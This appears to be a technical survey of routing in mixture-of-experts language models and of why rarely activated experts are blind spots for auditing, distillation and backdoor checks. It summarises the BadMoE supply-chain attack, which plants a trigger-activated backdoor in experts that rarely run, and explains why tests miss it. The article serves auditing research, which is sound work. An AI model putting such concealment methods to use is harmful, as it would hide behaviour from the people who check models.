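# Rarely activated experts as blind spots in evaluating, distilling and checking mixture-of-experts models for backdoors

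## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network, now usually a large language model, that runs only some of its parts on each piece of input. Many of its layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of one). Some experts may therefore run very rarely on the inputs a developer or auditor uses. How much can they learn about such an expert by testing the model, training another model to copy it, or scanning it for hidden behaviour?

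In distillation, engineers run a "teacher" model on a collection of inputs, called the transfer set, and train a "student", usually a smaller model, to imitate its outputs. The practice is routine. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes building the smaller Qwen3 models this way, and DeepSeek (2024) used distillation to transfer reasoning ability from its R1 models to DeepSeek-V3.

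The hidden behaviour of most concern here is a backdoor, a change that makes a model produce an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, but otherwise leaves its behaviour unchanged. In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider a supply-chain version, in which someone downloads an open model, plants the backdoor by further training, and uploads the result as an apparently harmless or improved copy. Their attack uses experts that rarely run on the targeted task. Running a model on chosen inputs tests only the experts those inputs activate, which is a strict limit, as the arithmetic of a single layer shows.

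### One token through a layer

In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer passes a token's vector of numbers through one feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many experts of the same kind. Some designs add a few shared experts, which run on every token. Writing $x$ for the vector that enters and $y$ for the vector that leaves, the layer computes

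$$y = x + \sum_{j} S_j(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $S_j$ are the shared experts, $E_i$ are the routed experts, and $g_i$ is the gate weight that the router gives to a selected expert's output. The last sum covers only the $k$ experts with the highest router scores for this token, so the scheme is called top-k routing. The software skips the other routed experts, which saves computation. For example, the open model OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024) uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token.

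In this made-up example, a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and a token's vector is simplified to a single number, 3. One shared expert outputs 1. The router's scores and the experts' outputs are as follows.

| Expert | Router score | Selected | Gate weight | Expert's output | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | yes | 0.625 | 4 | 2.50 |
| B | 0.30 | yes | 0.375 | −2 | −0.75 |
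| C | 0.15 | no | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | no | 0 | not computed | 0 |

The gate weights are the two winning scores, each divided by their sum of 0.80. The layer's output is 3 + 1 + 2.50 − 0.75 = 5.75.

Now suppose someone changes only expert D. The output for this token is still exactly 5.75, however D was changed. An auditor who recorded every intermediate value in the layer for this token would still have no information about D. A second token might have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60. The router then selects D and B, with gate weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so any change to D's output is multiplied by 0.75 and added to the layer's output.

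Wang and colleagues define a token's routing mass on a chosen set of experts as the total gate weight the router assigns to those experts for that token. For D, the routing mass is zero on the first token and 0.75 on the second. They show that if a modification changes each of those experts' outputs by at most some amount, the direct change in the layer's output is at most that amount times the routing mass. This bound applies to one layer, and a large routing mass makes a large effect possible but does not guarantee that the model's final answer changes.

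DeepSeek rescales the winning scores so that they add up to one, as in the example, whereas OLMoE keeps the original probabilities, which would leave A and B with 0.50 and 0.30. Some researchers instead let each expert pick a fixed number of tokens. This makes use of the experts perfectly even, but Muennighoff and colleagues point out that it suits text generation badly, since a generating model handles one token at a time. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in layer 3 has no special connection with expert 5 in layer 4.

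Shared experts are less of a worry for an auditor than routed experts, because they run on every test input. Li (2026) explains in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that they are meant to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each relearn it. Developers disagree about whether shared experts help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a layer with one shared expert performed slightly worse than an all-routed layer of the same size, and the Qwen3 models have no shared experts.

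### Usage, and why it has a fixed total

The usage of an expert is the fraction of tokens in a stated data set for which the router selects it. For $T$ tokens,

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of tokens that select expert } i}{T}$$

The router selects exactly $k$ routed experts for each token, so $T$ tokens produce $kT$ selections in a layer. Dividing by $T$ shows that the layer's usages add up to $k$ on any data, or $\sum_i r_i = k$. If the router spread its choices evenly over $N$ experts, each would have a usage of $k/N$, which is 6.25% for the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models with 128 experts and 8 active.

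| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Usage if even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models | 128 | 8 | 6.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |

So a usage of 2% is ordinary in Kimi K2 and very low in Mixtral. Li's survey describes a trend towards more experts with only a few active, which lowers the baseline even when all experts are used equally.

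Because the total is fixed, heavy use of some experts also forces light use of others. In the four-expert layer, the usages must add up to 200%, so if A and B each run on 95% of tokens, C and D share the remaining 10%. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found such concentration in real routers, where small groups of experts received between 12% and 66% of the routing mass, depending on the layer.

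Usage counts selections and ignores gate weights, so a selection at weight 0.02 counts as much as one at 0.9. It also depends on the data set as well as the model. The same expert can have a usage of 10% on computer code and almost zero on French poetry.

### What load balancing balances

Unless training discourages it, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router sends them still more tokens. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) calls this routing collapse. Muennighoff and colleagues let it happen in an experiment. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, all tokens initially went to one expert, and a second expert later took some of them. They called the remaining experts "dead weights".

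The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which established the modern sparse layer, penalised the variation in load between experts. The form now common is

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that select expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it over the same batch. In the four-expert layer, even routing has $f_i = 0.5$ and $P_i = 0.25$ for every expert, so $L = 2$. If all tokens go to A and B with probability 0.5 each, $L$ rises to 4.

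Both quantities are computed over a whole batch, so they can be even across experts when the routing of each kind of text is not. Suppose half of the batch is prose and half is code, with every prose token going to A and B and every code token going to C and D. Each expert still has $f_i = 0.5$ and $P_i = 0.25$, so the penalty is 2, the same as for perfectly even routing. But someone who tests this model only on prose never runs C or D.

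How far this happens depends on the batch over which developers compute the penalty. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, explain that most training software computed it on a micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one processor handles at a time. Those sequences often come from a single domain, so the penalty forced the model to use its experts evenly within each domain, such as code or mathematics. Qiu and colleagues pooled the selection counts over the whole global batch. No expert's usage on their code or mathematics data exceeded 0.15 with micro-batch balancing, but many experts' usage exceeded 0.2 on mathematics with global balancing. Global balancing also improved the models' performance, raising a 15-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 48.1 to 54.3. Developers thus have a good reason to choose global balancing,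 which leaves usage more uneven within each domain, and Qwen3's developers adopted it.

DeepSeek-V3 balances the load on its experts differently, by adding a bias to each expert's score when choosing the top $k$. After every training step, it lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens over the whole batch and raises the bias of those that received too few. The gate weights still come from the unbiased scores. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that this method cut a measure of global imbalance from 0.937 to 0.027, with almost no change in the model's prediction error. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within any one sequence.

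A figure like 0.027 describes the data on which it was measured and may not hold for an auditor's few thousand prompts, which will have a different mixture of subjects.

Working out what each expert is for and writing prompts to match may not solve this problem, because most experts seem to do several unrelated jobs, and knowing one is a poor guide to the rest. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into interpretable features. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 in one group. The average in a late layer was 10.8 groups for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. Both averages are below the random one, which leaves room for some specialisation, and Muennighoff and colleagues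 do report that OLMoE's experts specialise by domain and vocabulary.

### Four meanings of "dormant"

Researchers call experts dormant, idle or underused in at least four situations, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

An expert may have low usage over broad data, such as a large mixture of web text, code and books. "Rarely activated" is the clearest term for this, provided that the data set is named. The name is needed because the evidence is a count of how often the expert was selected on that data set alone.

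Low usage on a single task is a weaker property. Wang and colleagues count how often each expert is selected on a sample of data from the task they attack, and they call the rarely selected ones "task-underutilized". An expert that the model rarely uses for sentiment classification may be used often when it writes code. Such an expert is a blind spot for someone who tests only sentiment classification, but may not be one for someone with a wide test set.

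Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use "dormant" in another sense in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, for an expert that gets a low router score on a particular token although it matters on other inputs. To value an expert, they took badly predicted tokens that had selected it, removed the expert, shared its gate weight among the others, and measured how much the prediction error rose. Adding this value to the router's scores improved factual accuracy by an average of 3.1% over three benchmarks. Their method also moves active experts from some layers to others, so part of the gain may come from this change rather than from better choices within a layer. More important for an auditor, an expert that the sample never activates gets no value, because the value is measured only on tokens that already select the expert. Dormancy in this sense therefore doesn't show how often an expert is used overall.

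Some experts have little effect on the output even when they run. Counting how often an expert is selected cannot show this. The test is to remove the expert and see whether the prediction changes, which is how *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) defines functional importance. That study rightly treats the common assumption that routing statistics reveal importance as a hypothesis to test. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert that the model had selected on its own and compared the result with removing a matched control expert, using 64 prompts for each concept. Removing the selected expert did not reliably reduce the model's certainty more than removing the control did. The other experts may have compensated, and for one concept, clock times, the model was already 99.98% certain, so its certainty had little room to fall.

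Other experts matter a lot. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) found that removing two of the 1,664 routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open model, lowered average accuracy on nine tasks by 8.9 points more than removing two random experts from the same layers. One of the two accounted for most of the loss. In OLMoE, the nearest equivalent made a difference of 0.17 points, within the measurement error.

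## How unevenly trained models use their experts

*The Illusion of Specialization* makes the strongest claim of uneven use. It reports that in layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 128 experts received 67.0% of the routing mass on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, compared with the 3.9% they would have received under even routing. The other 123 experts averaged 0.27% each, about a third of an even share. These figures depend heavily on the choice of tokens.

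### A few experts that nearly always win

The researchers sorted the MMLU subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics and business and law, and ranked each layer's experts by their average router probability in each domain. From the experts that ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, they kept those with the best combinations of high and steady rank, and called them the layer's "standing committee". Each committee had one to five members.

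The table gives the range of committee shares across layers and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts receive equal routing mass and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated coefficient for a layer in which the same $k$ experts split every token equally.

| Model | Smallest committee share | Largest committee share | Measured Gini | Gini if the same $k$ experts always won |
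| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 14.5% (layer 5, one expert) | 44.0% (layer 16, three experts) | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.4% (layer 16, one expert) | 70.5% (layer 19, four experts) | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.2% (layer 48, one expert) | 67.0% (layer 33, five experts) | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The measured coefficients are close to those in the last column, so the routers behaved almost as if they had a fixed list of top experts. Unless they state otherwise, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. If these did, the router was handling nearly the same token every time, which would explain why the nine domains shared most of their leading experts.

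A second test, on 1,000 web passages in ten languages, weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The endings of web passages vary more than those of test questions, although many may have been full stops. In this test, the shares for committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranged from 12% to 66%, as mentioned earlier, with the highest in the shallowest layer reported.

Counts over all tokens are much more even. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) counted selections in layer 1 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite over 122 prompts, and each of the 64 experts received between 800 and 1,400. At six selections per token, that implies roughly 8,500 to 15,000 tokens. Any two experts together received at most 5.3% of the selections, whereas the two committee members in layer 1 held 34.8% of the routing mass on MMLU. Gate weights could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. On a single prompt, however, the same layer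 relied on only about six experts.

Suppressing the committee experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct MMLU answers from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and left about a third of the questions unanswered. The researchers did not suppress an equal number of other experts for comparison, so some of the damage may come from disturbing the layer rather than from losing these particular experts.

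### The low end of the distribution

An auditor has more reason to worry about the least used experts than the most used. The most helpful figures would be the shares of experts that run on fewer than 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of tokens in a broad data set. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these thresholds are about 1/6, 1/60 and 1/600 of the rate at which each expert would run if all were used equally. Such figures are hard to find for recent models with 128 or more experts per layer, and the available evidence only gives indirect bounds on them.

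In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the outputs of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B into about a million interpretable features per layer. They counted an expert as "dominating" a feature if it supplied at least 20% of that feature's activation over 1.5 billion tokens. In each of the three layers, all 128 experts dominated some features, so none was completely idle. But an expert that ran on only a thousand of those tokens could still dominate a feature that occurs only there, so the result doesn't rule out experts that are almost never used.

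A tighter limit follows from *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They ran six models on 1,152 documents covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, split into two halves of 576. They used at most 2,048 tokens per document, so each half had at most about 1.18 million tokens. They scored every neuron, one of the small units that make up an expert, by its contribution to the layer's output. If an expert never runs, all of its neurons score zero.

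In both Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 59,093 of the 5.2 million neurons scored zero. Each expert has 512 neurons, so at most 115 (1.1%) of a model's 10,240 experts (256 in each of 40 layers) can have received no tokens. The true number could be much lower, because some of the zeros may belong to dead neurons in experts that did receive tokens. All the remaining neurons had positive scores in both halves, so no expert ran in only one half. If many experts ran on only about one token in a million, some should have run in just one half.

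So almost every expert in the two models ran at least occasionally on this mixture of text. The number that fell below 0.01% is unknown, because an expert at that threshold would still have received up to 118 tokens in each half.

Other reports of a long tail are weaker than they first appear. *SmallThinker* (2025) reports that 70% to 80% of the experts in a 21-billion-parameter model each ran on fewer than 14% of tokens in sets of school mathematics, programming, Wikipedia and Chinese Wikipedia text, while the rest ran on 40% to 60%. That division is steep, but if a fifth of the experts run on at least 40% of tokens, average usage is at least 8%, so usage below 14% may be ordinary.

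*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports a long tail that needs similar care. On the mathematics data set math7K, a few of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts had activation rates above 10%, while a long tail of experts had rates below 2%, eventually approaching zero. These rates are probably shares of all selections rather than usages. The usages in each layer of this model must add up to 600%, and a few experts above 10% with the rest below 2% would fall far short of that unless those few ran on nearly every token. An even share would be 1.6%, so if the rates are shares, only the part of the tail near zero is unusual. That part shows that some experts are almost never used on mathematics.

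### What produces the tail

Balancing over large batches is one cause, because it allows uneven use within each kind of text. Activation maps in *DBES* (2026) show nearly equal use of experts across tasks in DeepSeek-R1-0528, but heavy use on knowledge and mathematics and sparse use elsewhere in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. This fits the balancing methods described earlier, since DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose training also penalizes uneven use within each sequence. This comparison is weak evidence that balancing is the cause, because the two models also differ in size, training data and number of experts.

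*The Illusion of Specialization* attributes models' heavy use of a few experts to sparse routing itself and suggests that load balancing works against this tendency. Its data come from finished models, so they can't show how much of the tendency is due to the routing design and how much to the training recipe.

Specialisation by subject is another cause. Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to describe the features that each expert dominates in layer 30. Expert 50 mostly dealt with Java and Android code, expert 57 with the code behind web pages, and expert 93 with geography and weather. If expert 50 did nothing else, the amount of Java in a data set would limit how often it was used. Most experts probably do other things too, as Lasy and colleagues found in other models. A balancing penalty would encourage this by steering extra tokens to idle experts.

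Language has a similar effect. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared how often models select each expert in English and in other languages, using translations of the same sentences. In one layer, for example, three experts ran much more often in Swahili than in English, and most of the others ran slightly less often. The pattern was almost always the same across models, layers, languages and subject domains, as expected given that total usage is fixed. In gpt-oss-20b, the 9 experts specialised for mathematics did not overlap with the 63 specialised for languages.

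Models also tend to use fewer experts for less familiar languages. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B spread English text more evenly over its experts than Hebrew text in most layers. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues, 2026) used 500 documents per language and found the same contrast in OLMoE between English and other languages, especially in the middle and later layers. An auditor who tests only in English could therefore miss experts that a model uses heavily in Swahili, and tests in one other language may exercise fewer experts than tests in English.

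Fine-tuning on narrow data could plausibly lengthen the tail of rarely used experts through the same feedback that causes routing collapse, as the experts already selected for the new task adapt to it and the others don't. But usage spread out in the measured cases, which involved broader training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained OLMoE further on 35 billion tokens, sampled evenly from seven languages, and its use of experts on non-English text became more even, closer to its use on English text. *MobileMoE* (2026) describes a small model for phones that used more of its experts on code, mathematics and knowledge tasks as it moved from pre-training through to supervised fine-tuning. Neither result shows what fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of a single task would do.

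### How usage changes with the data

Zhou and colleagues re-examined the specialisation that Muennighoff and colleagues reported in OLMoE in 2024, adding newer models and looking at the neurons inside each expert. For each domain, they selected the highest-scoring 1% of neurons in a layer and checked which experts contained them. The top tenth of experts held between 53% and 84% of these neurons, depending on the model, compared with about 10% if the neurons had been spread evenly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13 of the 128 experts held 77%.

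This measures contribution, which depends only partly on usage. A neuron's score adds up over every token its expert receives, which favors neurons in busy experts. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the number of tokens each expert had processed. With the selection widened to the top 6.25% of neurons, the correction reduced the share held by the top tenth of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 67% to 41%. Much of the concentration therefore comes from how often the experts run, but a good deal remains after the correction.

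Zhou and colleagues also measured routing directly. They used half of the documents to identify experts with unusually many neurons that were important to only one domain, then counted how often the router selected those experts on the other half.

| Model | Experts per layer | Share of experts linked to a domain | Their share of selections on that domain | Their share on other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
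| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 16.2% | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 13.6% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 13.4% | 32.1% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64 | 18.1% | 35.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 60 | 23.3% | 26.5% | 22.9% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 17.5% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, these shares imply that a domain's experts were used on average about 15.5% of the time on their own domain and 5.4% on the others, compared with 6.25% if all experts were used equally. So the typical specialist is used only a little less than average outside its domain. The averages could hide a few experts that almost never run elsewhere. The oldest Qwen model barely changes its routing between domains, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each model.

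Differences in vocabulary explain only part of this. Khandelwal and colleagues found a moderate correlation between how many tokens languages share and how similar their routing is in the final layer. But when Zhou and colleagues repeated their neuron comparison using only the 6 to 11 token types that occurred in every group of documents, the gap between domains was still 74% to 91% as large. The same common token can activate different parts of a model in a medical text and in a program. A test set that includes every word in the vocabulary may therefore miss experts that run only when those words appear in a particular context.

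### Rare everywhere, or rare on one data set

Most of the low usage that researchers have documented is on particular data. For example, some experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite are nearly idle on math7K. The near-even counts over 122 mixed prompts cover only one layer, but they suggest that many such experts would be active on other data. Experts that are idle on all data appear to be uncommon. They make up no more than 1.1% of experts in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Zhuo and colleagues found none in the three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they examined.

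Between these two groups are experts that run on perhaps one token in ten thousand of any broad data mixture. They would be the hardest for an auditor to test, because adding a few subjects to the test set would not make them run often. The evidence doesn't rule out a large number of them, and it gives no reliable estimate of their share. An auditor who finds a little-used expert on one benchmark should probably assume at first that the benchmark is too narrow, and count again on broader data before calling the expert rare.

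## What rarely used experts contribute

A rarely used expert may provide an ability that the rest of the model lacks, duplicate more frequently used experts, or have had too little training to do anything useful. If nobody has tampered with the model, an auditor who never runs the expert misses something important only in the first case.

Average scores can't distinguish a rarely used expert that matters from a useless one. Suppose an expert runs on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the prediction error on those tokens by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm), which cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a seventh of what it was. The average error over all tokens rises by only 0.0002 nats, which is almost the same result as removing a useless expert. The informative tests are therefore on the tokens routed to the expert.

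### Does usage predict importance?

*From Observation to Intervention* reports a test of this kind on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers measured each expert's usage on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then sampled 200 tokens for each of five layers per model. At each token, they removed the selected expert with the highest overall usage and recorded the rise in next-token prediction error. They did the same for the selected expert with the lowest usage. If usage reflected importance, removing the more heavily used expert would reliably increase the error more.

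The researchers found no significant effect of usage in any of 15 comparisons after correcting for multiple tests. They expressed the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, for which 0.2 is conventionally small. The values for usage ranged from −0.131 to +0.163. The margin of error was about 0.14 either way, so usage could still have a weak effect, most plausibly in the later layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the values were highest.

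To check that the method could detect an effect, the researchers also ranked the selected experts by their gate weight on the token itself. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the expert with the highest weight did more damage (d = 0.231), the only result they counted as significant. The evidence for it is weaker than they suggest, because its p-value in their second, rank-based test was 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01, and they had dismissed a result for another measure that fell short in a similar way.

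On this evidence, a less used expert matters about as much as a more frequently used one when both are selected for the same token. But the least used of the four to eight experts selected for a Wikipedia token often has fairly ordinary usage. An expert with a usage of 0.01% would probably not appear in a sample of 200 tokens.

A further experiment on OLMoE suggests that the experts selected in a single layer are largely redundant for most tokens but matter a great deal for a few. At 500 tokens per layer, the researchers removed the selected experts one by one, starting with the highest gate weight. In the five layers they tested between the first and the tenth, removing seven of the eight experts raised the error by at most 0.083 nats on average, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%. In the last layer, the average rise was 0.431 nats. The median there was below 0.02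 nats, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens the rise was at least 2.6 nats, a roughly fourteenfold cut in probability.

Experts also differ in how much a model depends on them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing three ordinary experts raised perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, from 8.70 to 8.71. Removing a few "super experts" made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produce repetitive output and lose their ability to reason. Nearly the same super experts were found with English, Chinese, mathematics and code data, so even a narrow test set should activate them.

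### Experts that the router passes over

An expert may also be useful but rarely activated because the router selects experts poorly. Hu and colleagues argue that routers favour experts that handle common patterns over those that hold obscure facts. They call an expert "dormant" when it has a low router score on a particular token.

They rescale each expert's value, the rise in error from removing it on badly predicted tokens, to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, and then select experts by

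$$\text{score}_i(x) = G_i(x) + 0.1\,v_i$$

where $G_i(x)$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ on this token and $v_i$ is the expert's rescaled value. They also give more active experts to layers in which a small disturbance harms badly predicted tokens much more than well predicted ones, and fewer to the other layers.

The term added by Hu and colleagues could have a larger effect than the small adjustment they describe. In a layer with 128 experts, the average router probability is only 0.008, so a bonus of up to 0.1 could send a large share of all tokens to a few favoured experts.

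| Model | Average on factual tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.01 → 49.95 | 38.49 → 39.70 | 86.43 → 87.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.12 → 43.57 | 42.25 → 41.89 | 20.02 → 17.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.58 → 35.49 | 29.55 → 33.21 | 36.16 → 34.56 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the largest average gain, but nearly nine-tenths of it came from two scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Its score on TriviaQA, which is closer to a test of recalling obscure facts, fell slightly. The evidence from Qwen3 is better, because changing which experts were chosen within layers gained 1.26 points on its own, while moving active experts between layers gained 0.41. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from using different experts.

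This supports the idea that some experts hold facts that the router fails to use, but it provides little evidence about very rarely used experts because the calibration set had only about 1,000 tokens. An expert used on 0.1% of tokens would run on about one of them, and would get a value only if the model had predicted that token badly.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested the router's choices more directly. They took a model's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the selected experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. They then compared the probabilities that each set gave to the next token of the correct solution.

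In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts hardly mattered on the 79% of tokens where the alternative sets gave the correct token an average probability above 90%. On the hardest 7%, where that average was 50% or less, the router's set gave the correct token a probability of 40.2%, while the best set gave it 60.6%. The router's set was the best of the 33 sets on only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance.

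The 20-point gap overstates the router's failure, because the researchers picked the best set knowing the right answer. The best of 33 reasonable sets would usually beat the router's set even if the router made the best choice possible in advance. The low rank is better evidence of failure, although the router's set came in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance. The router's set seems to have been a middling choice on hard tokens, rather than a consistently bad one.

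The candidates also had to be among the experts that the router scored highest for that token. In Qwen3, this pool was a quarter of the layer's experts, so the experiment left out those with the lowest scores. GPT-OSS-20B has only 32 experts per layer, so the pool included all of them, but those with high scores were still more likely to be drawn at random.

### How much training a rare expert gets

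Yoon and colleagues trace the router's weakness on hard tokens to the way training works. Let $C$ be the prediction error on a token, $s_j$ the router's score for expert $j$, $g_j$ its gate weight, and $h$ the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. The effect of a small change in the score is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ was selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

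Training raises a selected expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would reduce the error. For an unselected expert, the derivative of the error with respect to its score is zero, because the software never computed its output. In the four-expert layer described earlier, expert D might have predicted the first token perfectly, but training on that token would not have revealed it. The prediction error would not update D's own parameters either.

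Load balancing can send more tokens to an underused expert, but it works from selection counts and router scores, so it can't identify the tokens on which that expert would have done better.

A rarely used expert therefore gets less training than a frequently used one, though it may still get enough. The gap probably opens early, since earlier studies that Yoon and colleagues cite found that routing settles early in training and changes little afterwards. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, an expert with a usage of 0.01% throughout training still learns from a billion of them, compared with 625 billion for an expert with average usage in a layer that selects 8 of 128. An expert with almost no usage, like the "dead weights" that Muennighoff and colleagues produced by training without load balancing, is much more likely to be useless.

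Yoon and colleagues also retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favor the sets of experts that had done better. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B then solved slightly more competition problems at most of the attempt counts tested. The experts had not changed, so at least some of them could already do more than the original router used them for. Yoon and colleagues treat the gain as an existence proof. When tested on the old solutions, the new router did not raise the average probability of the correct token for hard tokens.

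### Rare overall, dominant on the right input

Low usage can also be what good specialisation looks like. Let $p$ be the fraction of tokens on which a certain feature appears, such as a place name from one region. If an expert's usage is $r_{\text{on}}$ when the feature is present and $r_{\text{off}}$ when it is absent, its overall usage is

$$r = p\,r_{\text{on}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{off}}$$

If a feature appears in one token in 10,000, an expert that runs on every token with that feature and on no others has a usage of 0.01%, even though nothing is wrong with its training or its router.

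*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) measured these quantities in toy models. Each model had to compress and rebuild a list of 100 numbers, which stood for input features, using one of ten small experts at a time. Networks often store several features in the same directions, which makes the features interfere with one another. This is called superposition. The toy experts shared directions less than an ordinary network of the same total size did, because a feature competes for space only with other features in its own expert. The paper calls a feature "monosemantic" if an expert stores it with little interference.

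They trained 100 models with a standard random start and grouped the experts by how many monosemantic features each one had.

| Monosemantic features | Experts | Overall usage | Usage when the features appear with others | Usage when they appear alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 387 | 9.6% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 138 | 9.6% | 30.3% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 13 | 8.4% | 40.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 14.7% | 100% |

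The expert in the last row shows the pattern most clearly. It ran on 1.4% of all inputs, but it ran on every input that contained only its own features. When other features were present, the router usually chose another expert. If real models behave similarly, a prompt that merely mentions an expert's subject might not activate that expert.

That row describes one expert out of 1,000, and usage in the other groups was close to the 10% average. Chaudhari and colleagues' geometric argument for an expert owning a feature also holds only when the router selects a single expert. The toy results therefore show that the pattern can arise, but not how common it is in language models.

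Some experts in real models appear to be narrowly specialized. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to describe experts from the 20 text passages on which each had its largest effect. One expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B dealt with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran, and one in layer 14 of OLMoE completed the rules of role-playing games. The researchers then wrote prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word.

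Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, a place in the top eight means little more than that the expert ran. Herbst and colleagues also stress that in 80% of cases the expert did not run on prompts written for other experts. But under even routing, an expert would not run on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% figure is weak evidence if they checked one token per prompt. Twenty passages show only where an expert acts most strongly, so the expert on Iranian districts may also do other work, like most of the experts that Lasy and colleagues studied, and may run about as often as a typical expert.

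### What disappears when engineers delete experts

Engineers prune mixture-of-experts models to shrink them, deleting the parts that seem least important on a calibration set. The abilities the smaller model loses are evidence of what those parts did.

Light pruning often reduces performance only slightly. Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons with the lowest scores across their five domains. All six models kept at least 95% of their average performance when a tenth of the neurons were removed, but between 44% and 88% when half were removed. These scores tend to be higher for neurons in frequently used experts, so neurons in rarely used experts were probably among the first removed.

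Usage is still a crude guide to which experts to delete. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compares five rules for deleting 10% of experts. Deleting the least used experts gave the best score on one benchmark but the lowest average, 46.6, compared with 47.7 to 49.0 for the other rules, so some of those experts were evidently worth keeping.

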